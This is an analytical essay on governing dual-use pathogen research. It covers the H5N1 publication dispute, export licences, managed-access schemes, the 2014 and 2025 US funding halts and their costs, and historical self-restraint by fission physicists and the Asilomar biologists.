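In December 2011 the government could not answer practical questions about redaction, such as who would hold the missing details and who would decide which scientists could see them. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later raised these questions. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

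American law made the task harder. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a later article about a different virus, explains that unpublished research information is subject to US export control, so a scientist needs a licence to share it with people outside the country, or even to discuss it with them. Cutting details from the H5N1 papers could therefore have kept those details from foreign public health laboratories, including those in countries where the virus was infecting birds and people. Full publication was the simplest legal way to get the information to the people who needed it most.

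The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of the US institute that funded the research, and a member of the NSABB. Most concluded that publishing cut versions and sharing the rest with selected people would not work. They wanted the journals to publish both papers in full later, after a campaign to explain the research to the public, and they agreed to extend the pause. Accounts differ on whether all 22 supported full publication.

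Several people at the meeting had a stake in the outcome, but their practical objections still deserved an answer because the US government had not produced the system it had promised.

Sharing the details with a few people did work once. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the Dutch government had issued an export licence so that a small group of health experts could receive sensitive information for the Geneva meeting, under strict conditions. This was feasible for a single meeting with a known list of participants, but nobody had a way to keep doing it for years with applicants from laboratories worldwide.

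### The vote in March 2012

A few days after the Geneva meeting, the US government asked the NSABB to look at revised versions of both papers. The board met on March 29 and 30. It heard from the authors and received a classified briefing and unpublished information about the spread of the virus.

According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority and the minority gave these reasons:

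| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the information? | Not from the revised papers | Yes, from Fouchier's paper |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve surveillance and preparation for a pandemic | It was unlikely to help much soon, and might distract from more important warning signs in nature |
| Is there a need for controlled sharing of sensitive results? | Yes | Yes |

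The majority also worried that if the United States held back information about a disease that mainly threatened other countries, those countries might stop cooperating. Flu surveillance depends on governments sending one another samples and data.

The board still warned that certain further information should stay out of Fouchier's paper because it would make misuse easier. Its general test was to support unrestricted communication unless the information could be directly misused to pose a significant risk in the near term, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. The first exception gives little weight to the longer-term trends that Lewis and colleagues want reviewers to consider.

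In April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the recommendations, as *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Competing explanations of the reversal

The official explanation is that the evidence changed. The authors had revised the papers and clarified what their viruses could do, and new information from the field suggested that the findings would help surveillance.

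Michael Osterholm, one of the six members who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, gave a different account in a letter that leaked in April. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) quotes his view that NIH officials had "designed" the agenda and list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained that officials cared more about getting the government out of a difficult situation than about carefully weighing the risks, but he did not allege a sinister motive. Osterholm directs the university centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

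Osterholm wrote that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research and would be affected by its decision. Nobody working directly to control H5N1 was there to say whether the details would help. He called the security briefing "useless", and it did not cover careless scientists who might try to repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a further, unpublished result, so Osterholm expected the board to face the same argument again soon.

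Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She replied that members had received a draft agenda a week before the meeting, and that NIH had no record of any comment from Osterholm or any suggestion of other experts to invite. She said officials from the US agriculture department and the WHO had represented surveillance and control. She added that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality and that many of them had found the security briefing helpful.

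Berns offered a third explanation, that the government "found out they couldn't make redaction work". Patterson's letter partly supports this, since it reports the conclusion, reached in discussions after December, that a secure way to share the details would take a long time to develop, if it was possible at all.

Osterholm joined the unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper, which is evidence that the agenda alone did not produce the result. The revisions and new information must have persuaded some people. Osterholm's criticism is stronger for Fouchier's paper, because members disagreed about how easily someone could use the details. Patterson's reply did not fully answer the complaint that the outside specialists had an interest in the decision.

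Berns's explanation is compatible with the other two. In December the members could choose a cut version of each paper. By March they were in practice choosing between publishing the details and keeping them from nearly everyone. A member could have voted to publish Fouchier's paper while still thinking it just as dangerous, because the safer, cut version was no longer an option. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the board's first assessment of the danger was wrong.

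### Reviewing the research too late

Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought somebody should have raised the question of misuse while the researchers were designing the experiments. The work clearly fell within the Fink committee's seven classes from an early stage. By the time the board had to consider who might copy the work, the researchers had already finished it, announced it and sent it to journals.

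The late review also had to be secret, to protect the sensitive details and the authors' interest in publishing first. Commentators who had not read the papers made wrong assumptions about them, and some leaks were inaccurate. Board members could not correct these errors without breaking confidentiality, and Ehrlich thought the board's reputation suffered.

Ehrlich wanted a presidential commission to replace the NSABB in this role. It would have its own staff, budget and agenda, and the agency that funded a project would play only a limited part in discussing it. The independent review body in the July 2026 policy is a step in this direction.

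*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* concludes that the 2012 DURC policy, which came out while the board was meeting, would have caught the H5N1 projects if it had existed when the researchers applied for funding. Under the policy, if an agency and a researcher could not agree on a plan for reducing the risk, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work, or refuse or end the funding. Redaction remained an option even though the government had just found that it had no way to share what an author cut.

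The health department took a different approach in February 2013, when it issued rules for funding similar H5N1 research. A proposal had to meet seven conditions, including that the researchers expected to share the resulting information broadly. If the results looked likely to need cutting, the department would not pay for the work.

This avoids the problem of redaction when people can predict the results. But the mousepox researchers had not expected theirs, and Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who followed the H5N1 case closely, says Fouchier's group was surprised as well. Funders can ask researchers to report unexpected results, as they do under the 2026 policy, but someone will still have to decide what to publish.

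### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government learned about the research from the argument in the United States. In *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the slides for a talk in Geneva, van der Bruggen (2015) recalled that ministers saw an export licence as their only instrument. European Union rules on weapons proliferation required a licence to send certain sensitive technology outside the union. Fundamental research was exempt, but the government maintained that this paper was not.

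According to Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov’t?*, Fouchier at first said he was prepared to publish without permission. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $100,000. He then applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012. Many Dutch scientists called the licence requirement censorship.

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the principle that it needed a licence. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to require one, citing the need to stop the spread of weapons. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. It held that the centre had no case because it had already received the licence, so the lower court should never have judged the matter.

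The proceedings gave neither side a lasting answer on whether scientists needed an export licence to publish their research. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen said most people assumed scientists still had to apply. To test the rule, a researcher would have to be refused a licence or go to court before applying for one. The government believed the proceedings had vindicated its approach.

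The courts also left open whether the research had been fundamental. Fouchier argued that it was, but at other times described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Van der Bruggen thought this was not very coherent. Many researchers would have the same difficulty, because promising practical benefits helps them win grants but weakens their case that the work counts as fundamental under the export rules.

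Export licences are an awkward way to control scientific papers because the need for one depends on where the information goes. Formally, Fouchier might not have needed one to publish in a Dutch journal, though readers around the world could have seen the article online within minutes. It is also hard to see how a scientist could get a licence before answering a question at a foreign conference. Similarly, lawyers who advised the National Academies pointed out that American export controls do not cover exchanges between US citizens inside the United States, however dangerous the information.

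Supporters of independent oversight can at least point out that the Dutch authorities could have refused, although they said yes. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had recommended a permanent advisory commission that scientists could consult at any stage. According to van der Bruggen, the government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

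### The botulinum toxin sequence

In 2013 researchers at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which worried people because no known antidote worked against it. The researchers raised the concern themselves and asked the journal to let them publish their findings without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. The journal agreed.

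Scientists later found that existing antitoxins could block the toxin after all. That removed the main reason for secrecy, and the sequence eventually became public.

This is the clearest case of self-screening among these disputes, and the researchers chose a limited remedy. They let doctors know that the toxin existed but withheld the information most useful to someone who wanted to make it. It also made sense to reconsider once it was known whether a treatment worked, because the danger depended on that.

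Lewis and colleagues argue that the decision may nevertheless have increased the risk in another way. Withholding a sequence can slow down defenders, for instance if other laboratories need it to develop tests for the toxin or check whether their treatments work. If that delays the discovery that an existing antitoxin is effective, the danger that justified the secrecy lasts longer. A scientist who withholds information because of such a danger should therefore make sure that the people working on the remedy have it.

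### The horsepox paper

In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox virus in the laboratory as part of work on a smallpox vaccine. This worried people because horsepox is related to smallpox. News of the experiment had come out the year before, and specialists were already arguing about whether the team should have done it. *PLOS ONE* published the paper after its committee for dual-use research reviewed it.

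Horsepox was not among the 15 agents and toxins in the American DURC policies of the time. Those policies would not have required even a US-funded laboratory to submit the project for review, so the journal's committee could have been the first to assess it for possible misuse. By 2018 the committee could decide only whether to publish the details, because people interested in the work already knew that the experiment had succeeded.

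*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* supported publication partly because of the export rules. Secrecy would have made it harder for American scientists to discuss the work with foreign colleagues, and could have made it seem that the United States was not complying with the treaty banning biological weapons.

### What the outcomes can reveal

Reviewers in these disputes nearly always ended up favouring publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* finds that journals' dual-use committees, editors and outside bodies all eventually supported publishing the research on the 1918 virus, H5N1, another bird flu virus and horsepox. The National Academies cite a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, in which about three-quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider biosecurity. None reported ever having refused a paper because of it.

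This record fits two explanations. Supporters of open publication can argue that the fears were exaggerated. Critics can reply that reviewers will nearly always find a reason to let a paper through if they see it after the work is finished, when the authors are waiting and the main result is already known.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used one of these papers in an attack, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. Five of the disputed papers appeared with their main methods and data: the 1918 study, the milk model, the two H5N1 papers and the horsepox paper. Suppose each had a 10% chance of contributing to an attack by now, which is far higher than most experts would suggest. There would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them had. If each had a 1% chance, the chance that none had would be 95%. Five papers are too few to distinguish a small risk from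 none, and even a small risk matters a great deal when the possible harm is a pandemic.

The same problem applies to the restrictions. Nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the botulinum toxin sequence if the Californian researchers had published it in 2013, or whether delaying the H5N1 papers for several months prevented any misuse. The harm from delay is easier to observe than the benefit, because a public health laboratory that can't get information can complain, while an attacker who gives up for lack of information doesn't report it.

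### Managed access

In March 2012 all NSABB members, whichever way they had voted, agreed that there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive results with selected people. Michael Imperiale and David Relman proposed one to the National Academies a few years later. A standing group of scientists, security specialists and representatives of the public would hold the sensitive information, give it first to people who could work on reducing the danger, and then release it to everyone. The system would cover privately funded research too, and Imperiale and Relman suggested that an international network of science academies could run it.

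The botulinum case roughly followed this pattern without any such group. It suggests that temporary secrecy makes most sense when someone is working on a remedy and can say what would count as success. Without the prospect of a remedy, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

Governments could also run such a system directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* listed options open to Congress, including federal review before publication and licences for the researchers allowed to see the results. It warned that such measures might reduce the number and quality of studies.

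In 2025 *Science* published an article on biosecurity screening by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, part of a Microsoft effort called *The Paraphrase Project*. The journal printed the findings, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a private non-profit foundation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want this material apply to IBBIS, explaining who they are and why they need it. IBBIS has requests reviewed before granting access and controls the most hazardous material more tightly.

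This arrangement settles most of the questions Campbell raised about redaction. One organisation holds the information and has rules for deciding who may see it, and the authors and the journal agreed to all this before publication. Because the organisation is outside the US government, the arrangement may also help with the complaint that Americans are withholding information from everyone else.

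It was an easier case than H5N1, however. The sensitive material was digital and no epidemic was threatening, so a delay of a few weeks would do little harm. During an outbreak, hundreds of laboratories might ask for the same details within days. To handle that, IBBIS, which had only about ten employees according to Longterm Wiki, would need many more people or a list of laboratories approved in advance. It also can't stop an approved reader from passing the material on, though it can set conditions and refuse that person in future.

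The latest proposals would apply managed access to the data and software that biologists use, as well as to papers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises two of them. One, from a policy article in *Science*, would restrict the riskiest pathogen data, which developers could use to train AI models, but leave most biological data open. The other, from *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), would make access to each tool depend on its risk. Carter and Butchello wrote the report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the non-profit from which IBBIS grew. The NTI still plans to define the risk levels and build a platform to demonstrate the system.

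The EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, wants the federal government to build a managed-access system for biological data. US agencies now keep their data in many separate collections, and AI models that can combine them create risks that the people who set up each collection never had to consider. The consortium argues that controls would let agencies share more data, because they could release sensitive collections to approved users instead of withholding them. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* adds that such systems should record who viewed which data, and that publishers, funders and security agencies should agree on criteria for cutting or delaying a paper.

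Access controls on data could begin earlier than the reviews of the disputed papers did. An agency can decide who may see a new dataset before anyone outside the project has a copy, whereas Fouchier's audience in Malta heard the main result before any security official read the paper. But controls can do little about data that is already public, because nobody can retrieve the copies people have made.

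## What review and bans cost research

Opponents of restrictions on risky research often argue that the restrictions do more harm than good. Nobody can reliably estimate how much misuse a restriction prevents, but there is better evidence about the harm it does. A restriction can stop projects, delay others with reviews and paperwork, and lead scientists to avoid a field. It can also leave people without a vaccine or treatment that the research would have helped to produce, which may be the greatest harm and is the hardest to measure.

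### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that seemed likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories earlier that year had prompted the decision. Guidance from the U.S. Government (2014) required work under contract to stop and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by stating in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

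NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. According to later figures from NIH director Francis Collins, reported in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, 21 projects were paused and ten of them eventually received money through exemptions. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* describes the other 11 as eight flu studies and three MERS studies. Opponents of the pause could argue that the ten exemptions show it covered too many projects, while supporters could reply that the exemptions worked as intended.

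The pause also disrupted work it was not meant to cover. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry received an order to stop projects that included monitoring circulating flu viruses. About a month later, an NIH official told the NSABB that the pause did not cover such monitoring and that NIH had sent clarifying letters to everyone it had originally contacted, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2014).

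The government expected its review of the policy to take 12 months, but the pause lasted 38 months, until NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). If the 11 projects without exemptions would otherwise have run the whole time, they lost about 35 years of work between them. The true loss was probably smaller, because some grants would have ended anyway and the pause applied to particular experiments, not to everything a laboratory did. But the figure leaves out the time the ten exempted projects lost while they waited, and any projects scientists decided not to propose.

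When the pause ended in December 2017, each project had to pass the health department's new review before it could restart. Ron Fouchier hoped to resubmit bird flu studies that officials had approved before the pause. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka planned to propose experiments his team had been unable to do. Officials had not yet decided what to do about a handful of the flu and MERS studies, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. None of these accounts shows how many of the 11 projects eventually resumed.

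### The suspensions of 2025

The next halt affected more projects and was less flexible. After President Trump's executive order of May 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would suspend projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and end its support for those run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. NIH would not consider requests for exceptions. It gave everyone it funded 12 days to search their own work for projects it had missed.

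Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. As an advocacy group, it is not a neutral source. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) also referred to "dozens" of suspended grants when it wrote to NIH that July on behalf of 40 organisations, but Treatment Action Group signed the letter, so the two sources are not fully independent. According to ASM (2025), the orders stopped experiments that had been standard in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years, delaying new drugs and diagnostic tests.

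How NIH chose the projects helps explain why the list was so long. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's statement about a disagreement with its infectious disease institute. The institute's staff had identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not meet it. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The suspended projects therefore probably included some that government specialists had already judged outside the definition.

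A short pause on every doubtful case is a reasonable way to avoid missing a dangerous one. But these suspensions last until the guidance and review body required by the U.S. Government policy are in place. A project suspended in June 2025 and still on hold in early December 2026 has lost more than a quarter of the term of a five-year grant.

| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Work on any disease-causing agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society |
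| Projects affected | 21 | More than 40 |
| Exceptions | 10 | NIH accepts no requests |
| Length | 38 months | Until agency guidance and a review body are in place |

### Delay and paperwork

The review system that replaced the 2014 pause stopped very few projects outright. *High Risk Research* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that NIH referred four projects for department-level review between 2018 and July 2025. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth.

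GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH's infectious disease institute let applicants avoid review by removing the work that required it or submitting a different proposal. The count of four projects referred in seven years leaves out anyone who chose either option, so it may understate how much research the review affected. Some of those changes may have made a project safer without reducing its value, while others may have removed its most useful part.

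There is hardly any evidence on how much time reviews take. When the pause ended in 2017, the microbiologist Paul Duprex told CIDRAP News that scientists had spent much time justifying their work while colleagues' experiments were on hold, but he gave no figure. The 2026 policy's 90-day target for independent reviews excludes the time researchers spend preparing their risk assessment and plan, because the 90 days start only when the review body has received both in full.

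For most scientists, the new paperwork will be a written confirmation that their project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers submit 50,000 applications a year and each confirmation takes an hour. That would occupy about 28 people full time, a minor expense across all of American biology. Projects that need a full review will face a far heavier burden, and nobody yet knows how many there will be. GAO reports that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the old DURC list, but the new policy has no such list.

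### Scientists who avoid the field

Most critics of the July 2026 policy worry less about the projects it clearly prohibits than about scientists avoiding any work it might prohibit. In an article that SEJ excerpts, Gigi Gronvall called this a "chill" and thought it was intended. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight of pathogen research but objected to the policy's broad definitions and severe penalties. It also found the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous, though that line determines whether a project is banned or only reviewed.

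Marc Lipsitch's uncertainty about how agencies will apply the policy is more telling because he favours stricter control. He had welcomed much of the May 2025 order, including its plans for tougher enforcement, more transparency and coverage of privately funded research. He said in Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution* that he would have been "95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it. But he doubted the Trump administration would implement it well, given its cuts to research funding and health agencies.

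The policy's defenders say these fears are misplaced. In a press release from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the government should "not fund research that could put [the American people] at risk". Taken literally, that would exclude most work on dangerous microbes. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued more narrowly that most biomedical research is enormously beneficial and that only work with extraordinary risks needs the closest scrutiny. HHS's *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* also states that research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests can continue under safeguards.

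Hospital infection specialists disagreed too. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, argued that ending the funding weakens the main defence against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap in existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill. Vangie Dennis, another consultant, was more favourable and highlighted the policy's focus on careful oversight and transparency.

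All of these people were predicting what scientists would do. ASM and its co-signatories had also warned in 2025 that the suspensions "threaten to drive researchers out of scientific fields", but they did not say how many had left. The 2009 survey of American life scientists found 69 who had dropped a project or experiment because they feared misuse, not because of a rule. A rule could have a similar effect, since even a small chance of losing federal funding for five years may deter a young scientist from a topic.

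Researchers could test this by comparing grant applications in the affected fields with those in similar fields that the rules do not cover, before and after each change. In the United States, if applications for pathogen research fell sharply after 2025, the funding cuts that Lipsitch mentioned would make it difficult to tell how much of the fall was due to the gain-of-function rules. Not every departure would be a loss, either, since supporters of the rules want some scientists to switch to safer work.

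### Vaccines and treatments that research might have produced

The GAO study is the most direct recent attempt to find out what this research has achieved. GAO staff searched for literature published from 2019 to 2024 and found 11 relevant sources: seven commentaries, two research articles, an e-book and a news update. They also reviewed seven policy reports on biosecurity and interviewed eight experts.

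GAO found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease. Seven of the eight experts agreed, though one of the seven thought the advances were only incremental. The experts were divided over how far the research had led directly to vaccines and treatments. Four said it had helped produce them for specific viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19, and four disagreed.

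Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Some of GAO's sources credited the research with adding to a body of knowledge that vaccine developers later used. Others counted a benefit only if someone had used the research directly to develop a product. The second test would make a great deal of basic science seem useless for many years, but the first is so loose that almost any research on a virus would seem to pass it.

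GAO deliberately chose experts with a range of views, so their even split doesn't show how opinion divides in the field. The literature it reviewed was mostly opinion. GAO also defined the research more broadly than the federal policies did, so the benefits it found did not necessarily come from the experiments that cause the most alarm. More interviews would not settle the main question of whether a particular vaccine would have arrived later, or not at all, without the research.

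The pause on gain-of-function research may have held back defences against disease, and MERS is one of the better examples. In 2014 scientists had no small laboratory animal for studying the disease, and Discover explains that they needed gain-of-function techniques to adapt the virus to one. Without such an animal it is harder to test possible treatments, and people in the Middle East were still catching MERS. Matthew Frieman, who studied the virus, called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause. The coronavirus researcher Mark Denison told the NSABB that the pause affected few laboratories, but that its effect on them was significant.

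An NIH official told the same meeting that the only exemptions he knew of so far were for work such as developing animal models of MERS and SARS. So in 2014 some of the most valuable projects could be exempted, although it took time. In 2025 NIH offered no exemptions for projects it had judged to meet the definition.

Invented numbers can illustrate how to weigh the harm of cancelling research against the benefit. Suppose each of 40 suspended projects had a 1 in 200 chance of bringing forward by one year a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. Cancelling all of them would lead to 2,000 more deaths on average (40 × 0.005 × 10,000). To offset those deaths, the cancellations would need at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill ten million people.

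Nobody can measure a probability that small, but specialists could say which projects carry most of the risk. If 22 of the 40 were ordinary tuberculosis studies with almost no chance of starting a pandemic, releasing them would save 1,100 of the 2,000 lives while adding very little danger. The argument from lost lives is therefore much more convincing against restrictions that catch a lot of low-risk work than against a narrow ban on the few experiments that could start a pandemic.

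### Safer methods and public trust

Supporters of restrictions reply that researchers may be able to get much of a stopped project's benefit in a safer way. During the pause, for example, Kawaoka's team continued to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, using a system with no live virus. This example only partly supports the reply, since Kawaoka wanted to go on to experiments with the virus once the pause ended.

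The 2017 rules required scientists to show that no equally effective, less risky approach could answer their research question. Lipsitch pointed out that this condition is easy to meet if the question is narrow enough. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread through the air, but he thought the answer was of little use because every strain in nature is different. GAO later found that the department's reviewers had seen no feasible, less risky way to answer "the same research question" in two of the four projects referred to them. A safer study of a different question might still have been about as useful for public health.

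If an agency rejects a dangerous proposal before the work starts, it can fund another project instead, and the loss is only the difference in value between the two. Interrupting work already under way, as the halts of 2014 and 2025 did, wastes more, because the agency has paid for part of it and trained staff may leave before it resumes. This is a good argument for reviewing projects before funding them.

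CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports another alternative from Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, who wants the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Better laboratories would reduce the risk of accidents but would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse of published research.

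Scientists would also suffer if the public stopped trusting them, and one report GAO reviewed warned that an accident with a modified pathogen, or its deliberate misuse, could damage that trust. None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research, although one of the eight experts was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Accidents can disrupt research even when they don't start an epidemic. In 2014, mishaps in federal laboratories led the government to halt experiments in other laboratories.

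Bhattacharya said the 2026 policy would strengthen public trust. It might, but a ban could also persuade people that scientists had been reckless all along, and he offered no evidence either way. GAO more modestly recommended that HHS regularly publish the number of higher-risk projects it supports, the outcomes of risk reviews, and the steps researchers had taken to reduce the dangers. HHS already shared such details about some reviews with other parts of the government.

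HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would be open about the scope of the research once a new policy was in place. Publishing those figures would show how many projects reviewers had stopped or changed, but not how many scientists had never applied or what they might have found.

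## Can scientific communities set norms that hold?

Bans and reviews would do less damage to research if scientists reliably avoided the most dangerous work by choice. A shared norm requires no paperwork, and it can influence companies and foreign laboratories that American funding rules do not cover. But scientists can easily announce a norm and then ignore it. According to Revill and colleagues, Sue Meek told the 2018 workshop in Zagreb that there is no point in introducing a code of conduct if compliance is not important in an organisation's culture.

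A norm holds if people who would gain from breaking it follow it anyway. This is hard to observe because scientists seldom announce the experiments they decided against, but a few episodes left enough letters, rules and public argument to judge whether a norm held.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had feared the consequences of a nuclear chain reaction since the early 1930s. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on interviews and the participants' papers.

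Szilard nevertheless came close to succeeding. In March, after German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Fermi went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. A rival laboratory in Washington promised to hold back future results. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, offered support, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that anyone could keep the important facts from military experts.

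The plan resembled managed access. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to withhold its results. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues also thought that a bomb was many years away, and that they would need to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. An American press release had also misled them into thinking the main result was already out. In early April Joliot cabled that his opinion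 was "to publish now", and the Columbia group then published too.

The next French paper, published on April 22, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

A second attempt worked. In early 1940 Szilard withheld one of his own papers, then persuaded a few others to do the same. The US government declined to help, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a few researchers. Breit expected to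 publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

The physicists had much the same reasons for secrecy in both years, but by June 1940 the German army was defeating France and few people still thought the danger remote. Breit had also dealt with two of Joliot's objections. Authors would still get credit for their discoveries, and they didn't have to trust rivals to keep a promise not to publish, because a few editors handled nearly every important American physics paper.

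One withheld measurement suggested that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a rare material they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

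The secrecy was also incomplete. Just before Breit's system took effect, two physicists at Berkeley published a result that was a step towards the discovery of plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. A norm against publishing dangerous results can't restrain scientists who don't recognise that their results are dangerous, and self-screening in biology has the same weakness.

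### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They wanted time to find out whether the results could be hazardous. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a set of precautions, which were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. They agreed that nobody should yet do the most worrying experiments.

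Asilomar is a weaker precedent for dual-use research than advocates of self-governance suggest. They often cite it as proof that biologists can govern themselves, but the meeting dealt with accidents, and the organisers deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up a programme to make weapons using the new genetics. An agreement about laboratory precautions could have done little to stop that programme.

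The meeting was also less orderly than its reputation suggests. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article, Ornes (2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. The participants talked mostly about technical questions and hardly at all about the people the technology might affect. According to Campos, they did not start drawing up guidelines until lawyers raised liability.

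Scientists wrote the first version of the guidelines, but compliance soon became a condition of funding for most American biologists. NIH issued its own rules in June 1976 and required its grant recipients to follow them. When Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved genetic treatment on patients abroad in 1980, NIH took away some of his funding. The rules were voluntary for companies, which did not depend on NIH grants, though many said they would comply.

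NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. This was possible because scientists could study the hazard directly, for example by checking whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Scientists cannot run a comparable experiment on deliberate misuse, so a norm meant to prevent it may be much harder to relax on the basis of evidence.

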